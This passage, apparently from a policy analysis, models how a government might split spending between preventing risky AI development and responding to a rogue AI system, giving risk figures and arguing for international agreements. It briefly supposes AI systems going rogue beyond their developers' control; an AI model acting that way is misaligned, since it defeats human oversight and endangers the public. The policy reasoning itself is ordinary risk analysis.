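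Any one government can also prevent only part of the risk. The calculation for a prevention-only strategy showed that much depends on the least careful developer, who may be in another country. Suppose a government's prevention spending affects only the developers responsible for half of each hazard, while its response works against a rogue system from anywhere. With A at 10% and B at 5%, prevention alone would leave a risk of 8.5%, and response alone would leave 5.0%. Dividing the budget about equally would be best, leaving a risk of 3.8%.

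About two-thirds of that 3.8% would come from foreign systems that leave no time to respond. Neither kind of domestic spending could reduce this part, so the government would need an agreement with the countries where those systems were built.
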